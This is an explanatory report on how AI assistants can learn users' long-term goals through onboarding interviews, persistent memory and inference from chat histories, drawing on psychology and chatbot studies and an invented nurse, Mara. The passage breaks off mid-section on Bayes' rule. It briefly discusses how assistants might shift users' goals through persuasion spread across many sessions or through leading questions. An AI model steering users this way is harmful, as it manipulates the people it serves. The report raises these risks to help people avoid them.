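# Learning users' long-term goals through dialogue, memory and onboarding in AI assistants

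## What a long-term goal is and how an assistant can learn one

AI assistants are conversational programs, built on large language models, that people use for writing, study, planning and advice. Early versions started each conversation afresh. Many now have persistent memory, which stores information about a user and carries it from one conversation to the next. In principle, an assistant with memory can help with more than the immediate question by taking into account the user's goals for the next few years. It has to learn those goals first, and it may get them wrong.

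Two older lines of research are relevant to this task. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long built user models, which are structured descriptions of a person's interests, skills and aims. They fill in these models by asking people questions at registration or by observing what they do afterwards. Psychologists have studied goals since the early twentieth century. Since the 1980s they have collected the goals of ordinary people in large numbers, and in a few cases they have followed up with the same people decades later.

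### Goals and things that look like goals

A long-term goal is an outcome that a person wants to achieve or maintain over months or years and that organises their smaller choices. Becoming a midwife within five years is an example. Four other things come up in the same conversations and are easy to mistake for long-term goals. A momentary request is what the user asks for in the current message, such as an explanation of how law schools weigh test scores. A preference, such as a liking for vegetarian food, guides the choice between acceptable options. A constraint, such as a holiday budget of 300 euros, rules options out. A value, such as honesty, guides conduct in all situations and is never completed.

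Gorges and Grund (2017), in *Aiming at a Moving Target*, use that last feature to separate values from goals, because a person cannot reach a value as an end state, though values guide which goals the person sets. However, Buchinger (2023), in *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age*, notes that some psychologists consider the most abstract goals indistinguishable from values. "Being there for others", one of the nine life goals in her data, could plausibly count as either.

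An assistant that misclassifies what a user says can give unhelpful advice. If it mistakes a budget for a goal, it will start suggesting ways to spend less to someone who would happily spend more if she had the money. It may also mistake a request for a goal and steer a user toward something she only asked about.

### The case of Mara

Mara, an invented user who reappears in later sections, is a hospital nurse. She has asked an assistant about law-school admissions for her brother and, on other occasions, about training for a half-marathon, which she has since abandoned. She wants to become a midwife within five years but has never told the assistant.

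An assistant reading Mara's history could easily record a false goal (law school), record a stale one (the half-marathon) and miss a real one (midwifery). "Wants to go to law school" would be an inferred goal, meaning one that the assistant attributes to her without her having stated it. It would also be an over-inference, a claim about a user that the available evidence does not support, since people often ask questions on behalf of relatives. A stated goal is one that the user has put into words as her own, and Mara has not told the assistant about midwifery. More careful reading might prevent the law-school error, but it would not reveal midwifery, because it is not in the conversations. Her job makes midwifery a reasonable guess, but a dozen other things that nurses go on to do would also be reasonable guesses.

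### How goals hang together

Much of what psychologists know about everyday goals comes from two research traditions. Robert Emmons studied personal strivings, the things a person typically tries to achieve through everyday behaviour. Brian Little studied personal projects, the undertakings a person is currently engaged in. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton et al., 2020) places both on a scale of days and weeks, and distinguishes them from major life goals, which shape a life over years and decades. In the paper's example, someone whose life goal is a high-status career might have the short-range goal of acing an exam or applying for an internship.

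Psychologists usually picture goals as a pyramid, with values at the top and tasks and single actions at the bottom. Each level is a means to the one above. In Gorges and Grund's example, someone who wants a career tries to show that she can handle a heavy workload by completing tasks A, B and C.

It is easy to work down the pyramid from a goal to likely questions, but hard to work up from questions to a goal. Anyone who knows that Mara wants to be a midwife can predict some of the questions she might ask. An assistant mostly sees only the questions, and a single question is compatible with many goals, including those of people other than the user.

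People also have many goals at once. In *Conflict among personal strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) had 88 undergraduates list 15 strivings each, then rate how much the strivings conflicted and how ambivalent they felt about each one. A profile that recorded only one main ambition would have left out most of what each student was trying to do.

Some of these goals conflict. *Study protocol for an adapted personal project analysis*, a plan for measuring how people's goals about exercise and diet relate to one another, adopts the usual definition that two goals conflict when pursuing one lowers the chance of reaching the other. Gorges and Grund separate conflicts over limited resources, such as time and money, from conflicts between aims that are incompatible in themselves. Training for a half-marathon and taking a midwifery course might compete for the same evenings, and more free time would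 resolve that conflict. More time would not help a person who wants equal relationships and also wants to dominate people, an example from Emmons and King. The difference matters to an assistant that finds conflicting goals in a profile, but neither kind of conflict is evidence that one of the entries is wrong.

### Why a person holds a goal

Two people can pursue the same goal for quite different reasons. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, built a model around this fact. Its central quantity is self-concordance, the degree to which a person pursues a goal from their own interest and values rather than from pressure or guilt. Researchers typically measure it by asking about four motives. An intrinsic motive is enjoyment of the activity. An identified motive is agreement with one's values. An introjected motive is the wish to feel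 worthy or to avoid guilt, and an external motive is reward, punishment or pressure from others. The score is then a subtraction:

self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

If Mara rates her motives for midwifery 8, 9, 2 and 1, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 10, her score is 17 − 3 = 14. An applicant who is going to law school mainly because his parents expect it might give 2, 4, 7 and 8, for a score of −9. The score doesn't show how strong a person's motives are overall, because someone who rates all four at 9 gets zero, as does someone who barely cares and rates them all at 1.

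According to Sheldon and Elliot's model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, so they reach them more often, and they gain more well-being from reaching them. Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*, pooled 77 studies and found correlations above .40 among the parts of the model, which is large for this field. Most of the data are correlational, so the review draws no causal conclusions. People may come to describe a goal as their own because they are doing well at it.

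Success and ownership may also have different benefits. *Personal Projects, Happiness and Meaning* argues that doing well goes with happiness, while "being yourself" goes with a sense of meaning. An assistant that looked only at whether its user was completing things would not learn whether those things reflected who the user is or felt meaningful to them.

### How long life goals last

The evidence covering the longest period comes from students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. At the start, 508 of them rated the importance of about two dozen life goals on a five-point scale. Atherton and her co-authors reached 251 of them again at about age 40. They grouped the goals into seven domains (economic, aesthetic, social, family, political, hedonistic, religious) and calculated rank-order stability, the correlation between the early and late ratings. A correlation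 near 1 means that the people who cared most about a domain at 18 were still those who cared most about it at 40, while a correlation near 0 means that the early ratings do not predict the late ones.

Across the whole period, the average correlation was .49. Religious goals were the most stable at .63, followed by family goals at .58. Economic goals, which cover career and wealth, were the least stable at .36. The square of .36 is about .13, so differences in economic goals at 18 account for only about 13 per cent of the differences at 40. These correlations are corrected for measurement error, so the raw ones would be lower.

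Goals are much more stable over shorter periods. In *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004) had 298 students rate their goals six times during four years of college and reported high stability. Year-to-year correlations in the Berkeley data ranged from .70 to .89, and a different research group found correlations of .40 to .64 over two years. Values are not obviously more stable than goals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood* analyses German panel data in which ratings of openness to change correlated at .54 to .67 over intervals of about three and a half years.

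These numbers measure whether people keep their places relative to one another in how much they value a broad domain, so a designer should be careful about applying them to the particular aims an assistant records. A student who wanted to be a surgeon at 19 and a banker at 23 could give career success the top rating both times and would count as perfectly stable. Mara could move from nursing to midwifery without changing a single rating. Particular aims are probably less durable than the published correlations suggest, though these studies don't show by how much.

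The average importance of goals also changes. In the Berkeley sample, it fell in all seven domains between ages 18 and 40, most for political goals and least for social ones. Atherton and her co-authors had expected this because, in theory, people drop goals as they run short of time and energy, achieve some goals, or pass the age for others. Sheldon and Kasser (2001) compared the strivings of 108 adults aged 17 to 82 and found that the content and maturity of those strivings differed by age. Because the study compared different people, it cannot show that any one of them changed.

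A goal can stay important to people after they reach it or can no longer reach it. Buchinger, Richter and Heckhausen (2022), in *The Development of Life Goals Across the Adult Life Span*, tracked nine life goals in survey data from 52,052 German adults. Having children stayed important to people who already had them and to people past the age at which they could. Buchinger found that adults who had put a high priority on children in their twenties and remained childless had poorer mental health and well-being in midlife, and that letting go of the goal was associated with better well-being. An assistant that keeps raising an old ambition could make letting go harder. This is an extrapolation from survey data on one very weighty goal, and it may apply less to lighter goals such as running a half-marathon.

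### When a recorded goal is right

In the rest of this report, a recorded goal is right if the user endorses it on reflection, without having been led to it. We call such a goal an endorsed goal. This standard is a stipulation. The obvious alternative is to judge by behaviour, on the view that people's real goals are the ones they act on.

An assistant can't tell from a user's behavior alone whether the user considers a goal their own. Sezer and colleagues open their review with an example from Andre Agassi's autobiography. His father started him in tennis at the age of two and gave him no say, and when Agassi became the best player in the world in 1995, he felt empty. An assistant with his calendar and training logs would have confidently recorded becoming the best player as his goal, but those records couldn't show whether, on reflection, he would have called that goal his own.

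A person can endorse a goal without high self-concordance. A woman may look after her ageing father largely from duty, score low on self-concordance, and still say after thought that she means to do it. The assistant would then be right to record this as her goal, though her motives may affect what help she needs.

A goal is harder to check than a fact. An assistant can check Mara's date of birth against her passport, but for her goals it has only her answer, and the question can affect that answer because some goals take shape only when somebody asks. Suppose the assistant asks Mara, who is a nurse, whether she has thought of becoming a midwife, and she says yes because she has wanted to for a while. Another nurse who had never considered it might find the idea appealing and also say yes, and the two transcripts would look the same.

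Even the form of a question limits the answers. Buchinger points out that most life-goal questionnaires offer six to eight fixed domains, whereas when a study let older women describe their possible future selves in their own words, sorting the replies took 24 categories.

The assistant may also have influenced a user's goal long before it asks about it. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list shifts in users' goals among the possible effects of prolonged chatbot use, and argue that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. They review other people's findings and call for measurement, so the size of the effect is still unknown. If the effect is real, a user could sincerely endorse a goal that came from a year of conversations with the assistant.

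The standard has two further limits. It tests only the entries in a profile, so an empty profile passes even though it misses everything Mara wants, and omissions need a separate count. It is also easy to satisfy with platitudes. The German adults in the study by Buchinger and colleagues rated a happy relationship, having children and being there for others as most important through nearly all of adult life. An assistant could write "wants a happy relationship" into every profile without reading anything the user had written, and most users would agree. The accuracy a method reaches without any information about the individual is its baseline, and a claim to have learned someone's goals means little unless the method beats that baseline.

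### Four routes to a user's goals

An assistant can learn a user's long-term goals by asking about them. A dialogue held for this purpose is a goal interview, and it often belongs to onboarding, the first session or sessions in which an assistant collects information before regular use. The assistant can also infer goals from the requests in past conversations. It can store what it has learned in a user profile, an organised summary that it draws on, whether or not the user can see it. Each entry should carry its provenance, meaning the message it came from, the date, and whether the user stated the goal or the assistant inferred it. The assistant can also let the user read and edit the profile. In Mara's case, the assistant can infer law school and the half-marathon from her past conversations, but she will have to tell it about midwifery, either by answering a question or by adding an entry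 herself.

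## Interviewing users about their goals

A goal interview gives Mara a chance to mention midwifery. It has to bring out goals she already holds without suggesting new ones. This is hard because questions that contain an answer are the easiest to answer.

The procedure below draws on health and career coaching and on chatbot experiments. It has not been tested as a whole. Experiments support some of its steps, but others are based on little more than common sense.

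### Eight steps

| Step | A good question | A leading one | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the interview is for and what the assistant will store | "I'd like to know what you're working towards over the next few years, so that my advice fits. I'd save a short list that you can change or delete. Is that all right, and is anything off limits?" | "To give you the best help, I need to know your goals. Ready?" | The leading version makes refusal sound like choosing worse help, and it leaves out the storage. |
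| Ask for an episode | "Tell me about a day in the past month that you'd like more of." | "When did your work last feel really rewarding?" | The leading version assumes that the goal lies in her work. |
| Ask why it matters and what it serves | "What would that give you, or make possible?" | "Is that because you want more responsibility?" | The leading version supplies a respectable motive that she need only accept. |
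| Separate "should" from "want" | "How much of this do you want, and how much do you feel you ought to do?" | "And this is really your own dream, isn't it?" | Only one answer to the leading version is flattering. |
| Ask what she would give up | "What would you give up for this, and what wouldn't you?" | "You'd take a pay cut for something this important, wouldn't you?" | The leading version turns "no" into a lack of commitment. |
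| Restate the goal in her words | "You said you want to 'be a midwife within five years'." | "So you're looking to progress in maternal healthcare." | The leading version swaps her aim for a vaguer one that she may let pass. |
| Ask for correction | "What have I got wrong or left out?" | "Did I get that right?" | "Yes" ends the leading version at no cost. The good question presumes a mistake. |
| Record what is undecided | "Which parts of this are still open? I'll save them as open." | "Shall I put you down for next autumn?" | The leading version turns an open matter into a plan. |

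The statement of purpose comes first because people can't decide what to leave out if they don't know that their answers will be stored in a profile. It also sets limits on the assistant's role. Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) told students at onboarding that their AI coach was for everyday wellbeing and goal setting and was no substitute for therapy (*Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*).

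An assistant should ask about specific episodes before asking about aims, because people are often wrong about their own general rules. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant, asked to describe a valid email address, wrote that it should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People can misstate their long-term goals in the same way. The AI interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) worded its questions to invite concrete stories instead of self-ratings. After hearing a story about a good day, the assistant still has to ask whether it points to a goal.

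Asking users why they want to do a task can reveal the goal it serves. For *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 sleep, fitness and life coaches and identified understanding a client's goals and motives as a core coaching skill. When 31 people tried AI coaches built on this advice, their satisfaction was higher where they said a coach had helped them understand their goal, but lower where they said it had helped them explore the motivation behind it. The researchers attributed the negative result to one unpopular coach that kept asking about motives and offered little else. Asking why once, or perhaps twice, is probably enough.

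The "should" question is a conversational version of the self-concordance score. If a user has a goal because they feel they should, the assistant should still store the goal, along with that reason.

Asking users what they would give up for a goal helps distinguish it from a pleasant idea and reveals conflicts between goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related exercise called mental contrasting, in which people compare the future they want with present obstacles before they commit. Users don't have to make the sacrifices they describe in conversation, so their answers show how they rank their goals but aren't promises.

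The same researchers usefully told their chatbot to keep its restatement of the user's goal short and to add no new information. The assistant then has to give the user a real chance to correct it. Over a week of use, 30 of the 38 students in the study by Shah and colleagues adjusted or rejected something the coach proposed. One of them wrote, "I aim for 180 mins of intense workout a week, not 30." But 30 of the 38 also accepted at least one suggestion without much change, so a plain "yes" is weak evidence that the assistant has understood.

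### Mara's interview

Suppose the assistant explains itself as in the table. Mara agrees, but asks it not to save anything about her health. It asks her to describe a day from the past month that she would like to have more often. She describes a night when the maternity unit was short-staffed and borrowed her from her own ward. She sat with one woman through nine hours of labour and stayed after her shift ended.

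Midwifery is now a strong guess, but the assistant should not mention it first, because her "yes" would then be weak evidence. It asks what made her stay. She says that on her ward she hands patients over partway through their care, and that for once she saw something through to the end. The assistant asks whether she would like to do anything about that. She replies that she has wanted to be a midwife for two years, has a list of courses stuck to her fridge, and plans to qualify within five years.

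In answer to the "should" question, she says she feels she ought to apply for the ward manager's job, because it pays better and her mother keeps mentioning it. An assistant that had only seen her ask about management interviews would very likely have recorded management as her ambition. When asked what she would give up for midwifery, she says her evenings and some income for a couple of years, but she would not move to another city for now.

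The assistant writes, "Be a midwife within five years, without moving for now," and asks what it has got wrong or left out. Mara changes the second half to "without moving until my brother has started law school", which also rules out law school as a goal of her own, as her earlier questions about admissions might have suggested. The assistant asks where the half-marathon stands, and she says she gave it up in the spring. She hasn't decided whether to study full time or part time.

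The profile now records one goal in her own words, with its date and source message. It also records a constraint (no move yet), an open question (full time or part time), and a note that she sees the manager's job as something she ought to want.

This example favors the method because Mara already had a goal and only needed a chance to mention it. Another nurse could tell the same story and have no plans. The right result for her would be no entry, or a note that she enjoyed the shift. But an interviewer who thinks every interview must end with a goal will get her to name one even though she has none.

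### Motivational interviewing

The habit of holding back advice comes largely from motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could work this way. They first interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential clients, and concluded from the interviews that a coach should facilitate rather than prescribe. They then built a GPT-4 chatbot that conducts the first conversation of Active Choices, an established exercise-coaching programme from Stanford. The chatbot asks about a person's history, circumstances and obstacles before it proposes a plan.

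Sixteen people each had one session with the chatbot, and trained coders reviewed the transcripts. The coders judged 93 per cent of the chatbot's coded behaviour to be either consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral, a better result than GPT-4 achieved without the special design. Participants said they felt comfortable sharing concerns. The sample is small and the 93 per cent includes neutral behaviour, but the study makes it plausible that a model can keep up a motivational interviewing style through a whole onboarding conversation. The coding scheme doesn't measure whether the chatbot drew out the right goals.

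A goal interview can borrow motivational interviewing's open questions and its practice of reflecting a client's words back to her, but it should be more careful about adopting the method's purpose. Counsellors use motivational interviewing to strengthen a person's motivation for change by exploring and resolving her ambivalence. That suits someone who has come because she wants to exercise more. An assistant filling in a profile should not try to resolve the user's ambivalence. If Mara is undecided between midwifery and staying where she is, the assistant should record that she is undecided.

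### SMART goals and the pull towards what is easy to measure

SMART is a checklist for wording goals, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It goes back to a 1981 article for managers and is now common in wellbeing programmes and in the prompts of AI coaches. It turns an aim into something a person can start on and check. For example, Mara's aim to "be a midwife" could become "apply to two courses by the end of January", which gives her something to do on Monday.

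Chatbots are good at helping people make their goals more specific. In December 2024, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues had 543 UK adults use one of five chatbots to set a personal goal and plan how to act on it. A control version explained the principles of good goals and then recorded whatever people typed. A scripted version led them through the steps in order. The other three used the script and added suggestions from GPT-4o, feedback, or both. The feedback versions checked each goal for a precise time and a measurable outcome, and did not continue until it had both.

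Raters then scored every goal from 0 to 4 for its time frame and measurability. The control group averaged 2.15, the scripted version 2.74, the version with feedback 3.41 and the full version 3.62. Adding suggestions to the script made no difference. However, people who had used the full version reported less intention to act on their plans than the control group did (means of 5.22 and 5.87).

This last result comes from a single question in an exploratory analysis, so it may not hold up. If it does, one possibility is that people saw for the first time how much their goal would require and decided against it. That could be a good outcome, since it would save them effort and keep a goal they weren't going to pursue out of their profile. A worse possibility is that having to give dates and numbers made the goal feel less like their own. The researchers discuss both possibilities, but their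 data cannot distinguish between them.

If a chatbot won't proceed without a date and a number, a user can switch to a different goal that already has them instead of working them out for the goal she has. This switch cannot be detected from the specificity score. Someone who wants to be closer to her father may end up with "phone Dad twice a week". That is a reasonable step, but a poor substitute as the stored goal, because she could meet it for years and be no closer to him. The trial did not measure how often people make such a swap.

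It would help if the profile recorded the aim in the user's own words, however vague, and listed any SMART step separately under it as one way of getting there. Users may not miss the SMART checklist much. In the regression by Srinivas and colleagues, none of the SMART questions was significantly related to how satisfied people were with a coach.

### The Leon trial

The most informative experiment so far on AI goal interviews compares a chatbot with a written form that asks about much the same topics. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomised 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to three groups, all of which set three career goals for the coming month. The control group simply typed in their goals. The second group first answered five written prompts about their career background, the activities that energised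 them, their priorities and their coming constraints. They then drafted their goals and checked whether each was a "should" or a "want". The third group talked to "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which asked about their background, energising activities and priorities and then worked out the goals with them. These conversations lasted 22 minutes on average and ran to about 49 messages.

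Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. The analysis covers the 323 people who finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. Effect sizes are in Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Control | Questionnaire | Leon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 105 | 111 | 107 |
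| Progress after two weeks (1 to 7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Specificity of goals (0 to 4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Self-concordance at the start (−8 to +8) | 1.76 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| Share of goals that were not about career | 13% | 11% | 40% |

Leon's users reported more progress than the control group, which had no support (d = 0.33, p = .016), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group (d = 0.08, p = .54). The questionnaire group's advantage over the control group (d = 0.24) was also not significant. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that a guided conversation works better than a good questionnaire.

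Leon had a clearer advantage in felt accountability, the feeling of having to answer to the goal-setting system for one's progress. Right after the session, felt accountability was higher with Leon than with the questionnaire (d = 0.43) or the control (d = 0.68). After two weeks, the difference between Leon and the questionnaire had disappeared (d = 0.09). The paper's title credits accountability with the improvement in progress, which is more than the results support. Accountability statistically explained a difference between Leon and the questionnaire, but those two groups did not differ significantly in progress. Progress did differ between Leon and the control, but there the path through accountability was not significant. People also rated their own progress, so those who felt accountable to Leon may just have been more willing to report some.

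The rows on specificity and self-concordance matter most for an assistant meant to learn its user's goals. The dialogue made people's goals much more specific, but self-concordance, the degree to which a goal is the person's own, hardly differed between the groups (p = .71), even though the questionnaire explicitly checked whether a goal was a "should" or a "want". The researchers suggest that self-concordance had little room to improve because everyone chose their own goals, and that it may matter more over months than over two weeks. Both explanations are reasonable, but with about a hundred people in each group, the trial could also have missed a small effect.

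An assistant should therefore not assume that a user cares deeply about a goal because it is specific. Schimpf and colleagues had a Claude model score each of these goals for its time frame and measurability, without information about which group it came from. Under their published instructions, "become a midwife" would score 1 point out of 4, because it has a clear outcome but no number or date. "Email three midwifery schools by 31 March" would score all 4, yet Mara would drop that goal if she gave up on becoming a midwife.

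One finding does favour conversation. Leon was instructed to act as a career coach but to put users' own priorities first, and two in five of the resulting goals were not about careers, whereas a form that asks for career goals mostly collects career goals. Leon's users who set at least one non-career goal also scored higher on self-concordance than those who set none (2.39 against 1.37), which might mean the freer conversation reached things people cared about more. But users were not randomly assigned to set non-career goals, and in the control group those who set them scored lower than those who did not.

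Of the 129 non-career goals in Leon's group, 48 were about fitness and health and 28 about personal finance. Only 9 were about family and relationships, which mattered so much to the German adults in the surveys by Buchinger and her co-authors. People setting goals for a single month tend to choose things they can finish in that time. But fitness and finance goals are also easy to measure, so the pattern is what one would expect if a coach's emphasis on measurable goals had some influence on what people chose.

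The trial has serious limits. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. More than a third of the randomised participants are missing from the analysis, and the losses were uneven across groups. In the first session, 84 people failed to finish, 53 of them in the questionnaire group, where the software held everyone for at least 20 minutes. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was. The specificity scores are exploratory, and 31 people, none of them in Leon's group, left no goal text to score. Most importantly, the goals were mostly career goals for one month, followed up after two weeks, so the trial provides no direct evidence about goals that people hold for years.

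*Bloom* (2025) followed 54 people who used an exercise app for four weeks, some with an AI coach and some without. Activity rose about equally in both groups, but those with the coach reported greater gains in enjoyment, self-confidence and their sense of agency in managing their exercise goals. Repeated conversations may therefore strengthen people's sense of ownership over their goals in a way that one session with Leon did not, at least for a goal as concrete as exercise.

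### Fixed questions and adaptive ones

The idea that a language model should question its user, instead of waiting for instructions, took its current form in 2023. Li and colleagues called it generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They described the problem as keeping a weighted sum small:

α · C + β · A

Here C is the time and effort the user spends, A is the gap between the model's predictions and the user's actual choices, and α and β set how much each counts. A model that asks no questions keeps C at zero but leaves A large. A two-hour interview might make A small but C large.

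In one study, GPT-4 asked people three kinds of question: whether they liked an example it had invented ("Are you interested in the following article?"), yes-or-no questions, and open questions. The 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three tasks: describing their taste in online articles, their views on when stealing bread is ethical, or their rules for valid email addresses. Some answered GPT-4's questions, some wrote a description of their preferences, and some in the article task labelled ready-made examples. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. Its predictions were better with answers to its questions than with written descriptions in most comparisons. People found answering the questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three tasks, though the difference was not statistically clear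 in the moral task.

That success would not carry over to a goal interview without some changes. Taste in articles is a narrow field, and a model can cover a good part of it with twenty guesses. What a person might want from the next five years varies far more, and a yes-or-no question can only test a goal that the model has already thought of. Mara's interview therefore has to start with open questions. Invented examples are useful for the step about giving things up, such as asking whether she would take a place on a course that started in September in another city. Yes-or-no questions are safest at the end, for checking details of a goal she has already named. Li and colleagues found no sign that the model's questions had shifted people's judgements. That is reassuring for a five-minute conversation about email addresses, but it is weak evidence about conversations on people's ambitions.

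Later work has been less encouraging about sophisticated questioning. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask more effective questions and reports better results than earlier methods, but language models simulated the users, and the paper acknowledges that real people could differ. Su and colleagues studied real people and found that follow-up questions tailored to a person's earlier answers were no better than four fixed questions at helping a model predict that person's decisions. They also mention another study in which adaptive questions did better only when the model could ask very few, which would fit GATE's five-minute sessions.

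Together with the scripted chatbot that made goals more specific and the questionnaire that did nearly as well as Leon, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from a well-chosen list of questions. A developer could start with the eight steps as a fixed script and rely on the model's flexibility to notice when the user's real concern lies outside the topic and to reword an entry after she objects to it, two tasks that a form does badly.

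### Directive and facilitative coaches

How an assistant asks questions still affects whether people stay in the conversation. Srinivas and colleagues had 31 participants each talk to five AI coaches, all running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, about a problem with sleep, fitness, habits or everyday life. One coach was directive and offered solutions from the start. Two were interrogative and kept asking questions, putting off any recommendation. The other two were facilitative. They gathered some background, made suggestions along the way and asked what the user thought of them.

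About 68 per cent of participants ranked one of the two facilitative coaches first, compared with the 40 per cent expected by chance. The facilitative coaches were in the top two for 61 and 58 per cent of participants, the directive coach for 42 per cent, and the two interrogative coaches for 35 and 3 per cent. The lowest-ranked coach had the most elaborate instructions for exploring purpose and motivation. Participants broke off well over half of their conversations with the interrogative coaches, and one complained that the exchange felt "one sided".

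This is awkward for a goal interview, which is by nature a string of questions. But the assistant can still help without advising users on which goal to have. Once Mara has named midwifery, it can tell her something useful about part-time courses before asking its next question. Preferences also varied with experience. Among people who used chatbots a good deal, 29 per cent liked the directive coach best, while none of the less experienced users did, though the less experienced group was very small. These rankings reflect how much people liked the coaches, and nobody checked which coach best understood its user's goals.

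Instead of only asking users what they want or telling them, an assistant can offer options. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with an AI model, most of them starting without a clear idea of what they wanted. One participant said that a model prompted to go one step at a time and offer choices "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", though people also felt that it wasted time before the writing began. Whether an idea came from the user or from the options matters much more for a long-term goal than for a poem, so an assistant should offer options when discussing how to reach a goal, but not when asking what the goal is.

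The student wellbeing coach was prompted to ask open questions and help students refine SMART goals, and it remembered earlier sessions. Shah and colleagues coded every message students sent during the week. Students took the initiative in about 21 per cent of messages, for instance by deciding on a next step, and stated a preference or set a boundary in about 10 per cent. They reshaped or rejected a suggestion in 6 per cent and went along with one in 5 per cent. The study had no directive coach for comparison, so the open style may not have produced this pattern.

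The researchers warn against reading too much into agreement, since people may comply because of social pressure. A student who answered "Yes, within 30 minutes of waking up sounds good" was agreeing to a plan framed by the coach. Another wrote, "I want a good balance between academics and social life." This goal fails most of the SMART checklist, but it is a better candidate for a profile than the first student's answer.

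## Inferring goals from conversation history

Interviewing a user takes up her time and may suggest goals she didn't already have. After a few months of use, an assistant can also learn from the requests she has made for her own reasons. This takes no effort from her, but she didn't write the requests to describe herself, so the assistant has to infer her goals from what she asked.

### From messages to statements about a user

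*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for this kind of reasoning, the General User Model (GUM). GUM reads emails and screenshots and stores short sentences about the user, each with a confidence score. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) adapts GUM to exported ChatGPT histories and makes goals one of its six categories of inference. The procedure has five steps.

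The system extracts observations, which record what happened without interpreting it, for example "asked how law schools weigh test scores, 4 March". In the chat version, each observation links to the message it came from, so every later inference can be traced back to its source.

A language model writes down its reasoning and then a proposition, which is a statement about the user that may go beyond what was observed. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, a wedding invitation on the screen supports the proposition "User is invited to friend's wedding" and, more speculatively, the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

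The model scores its confidence in each proposition from 1 to 10, and the system rescales the score to a maximum of 1. The proposition about the invitation gets 1.0, and the one about the suit gets 0.4. The system prompts the model to score conservatively because a window may have been on the screen for only a second.

**Retrieve related evidence.** GUM uses a keyword search to find older propositions on the same subject as a new one, favouring recent and varied results. A language model then classifies each result as identical, similar or unrelated.

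To revise a proposition, the model rewrites it to account for a new one. GUM had recorded that its user looked at ice-cream recipes while writing, and then that he sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each proposition had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The revised proposition, that he was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", had a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower a score. If a proposition's score falls to zero, it stays in the store, but by default searches no longer return it.

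One detail would need to change for long-term goals. GUM multiplies the relevance of each stored proposition by

exp(−2 · α · age in days)

where α is a decay score that the language model assigns. If α is 0.1, the bottom of the scale, a proposition keeps about a quarter of its relevance after a week and a quarter of one per cent after a month. That suits an assistant that needs to know which file someone is editing. A remark about midwifery from last spring would lose out to almost anything recent, so a developer would have to slow the decay a great deal or switch it off, which GUM's search function allows.

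### How accurate the statements were

In the main test of GUM, 18 people gave it their last 200 emails. Each then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They marked 76 per cent of the full system's propositions as accurate, compared with 74 per cent for a version that read each email in isolation and 73 per cent for one without retrieval. These differences are too small to show that the full system was more accurate. Its propositions were more appealing, however, winning 62 per cent of their head-to-head comparisons, against 46 and 42 per cent for the other two versions.

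Retrieval also improved the confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for an accurate proposition, 0 for an inaccurate one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. Every proposition with the maximum confidence was accurate.

The researchers call the full system well calibrated, but that is too favourable, because a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have had a Brier score of about 0.18. In a second study, five people ran GUM on screenshots of their own computers for five days. They judged 79 per cent of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a system would have scored by giving every proposition a confidence of 50 per cent. Most of the error came from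 too little confidence, which is safer than too much. A developer could trust the highest confidence scores but should not read the lower ones as probabilities.

The 76 per cent accuracy figure also lacks a baseline. One proposition counted as correct was that the user was "aware of the risks associated with investing", which is true of most adults. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that accurate statements can be trivial. The figure also combines goals with jobs, habits and moods, and someone's employer is easier to infer than their ambitions.

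The ChatGPT version did about as well. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences from their own histories and gave 77 per cent of them at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Participants had picked half of the 215 because they stood out, and the system had picked the rest for their sensitivity, so the figure doesn't estimate the accuracy of a typical inference. In one mistake, the system took a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about that person. In another, it treated a single request as a continuing pattern of behaviour, and the participant objected, "I only asked you one time".

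### The inference as Bayes' rule

Shaikh and colleagues note that what a language model does with new evidence "can be loosely interpreted as Bayesian updates". But GUM asks the model how much evidence it has, rather than calculating a probability. Calculating the probability for Mara shows what that question leaves out.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal once a user has asked a question:

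P(goal | question) = P(question | goal) × P(goal) / P(question)

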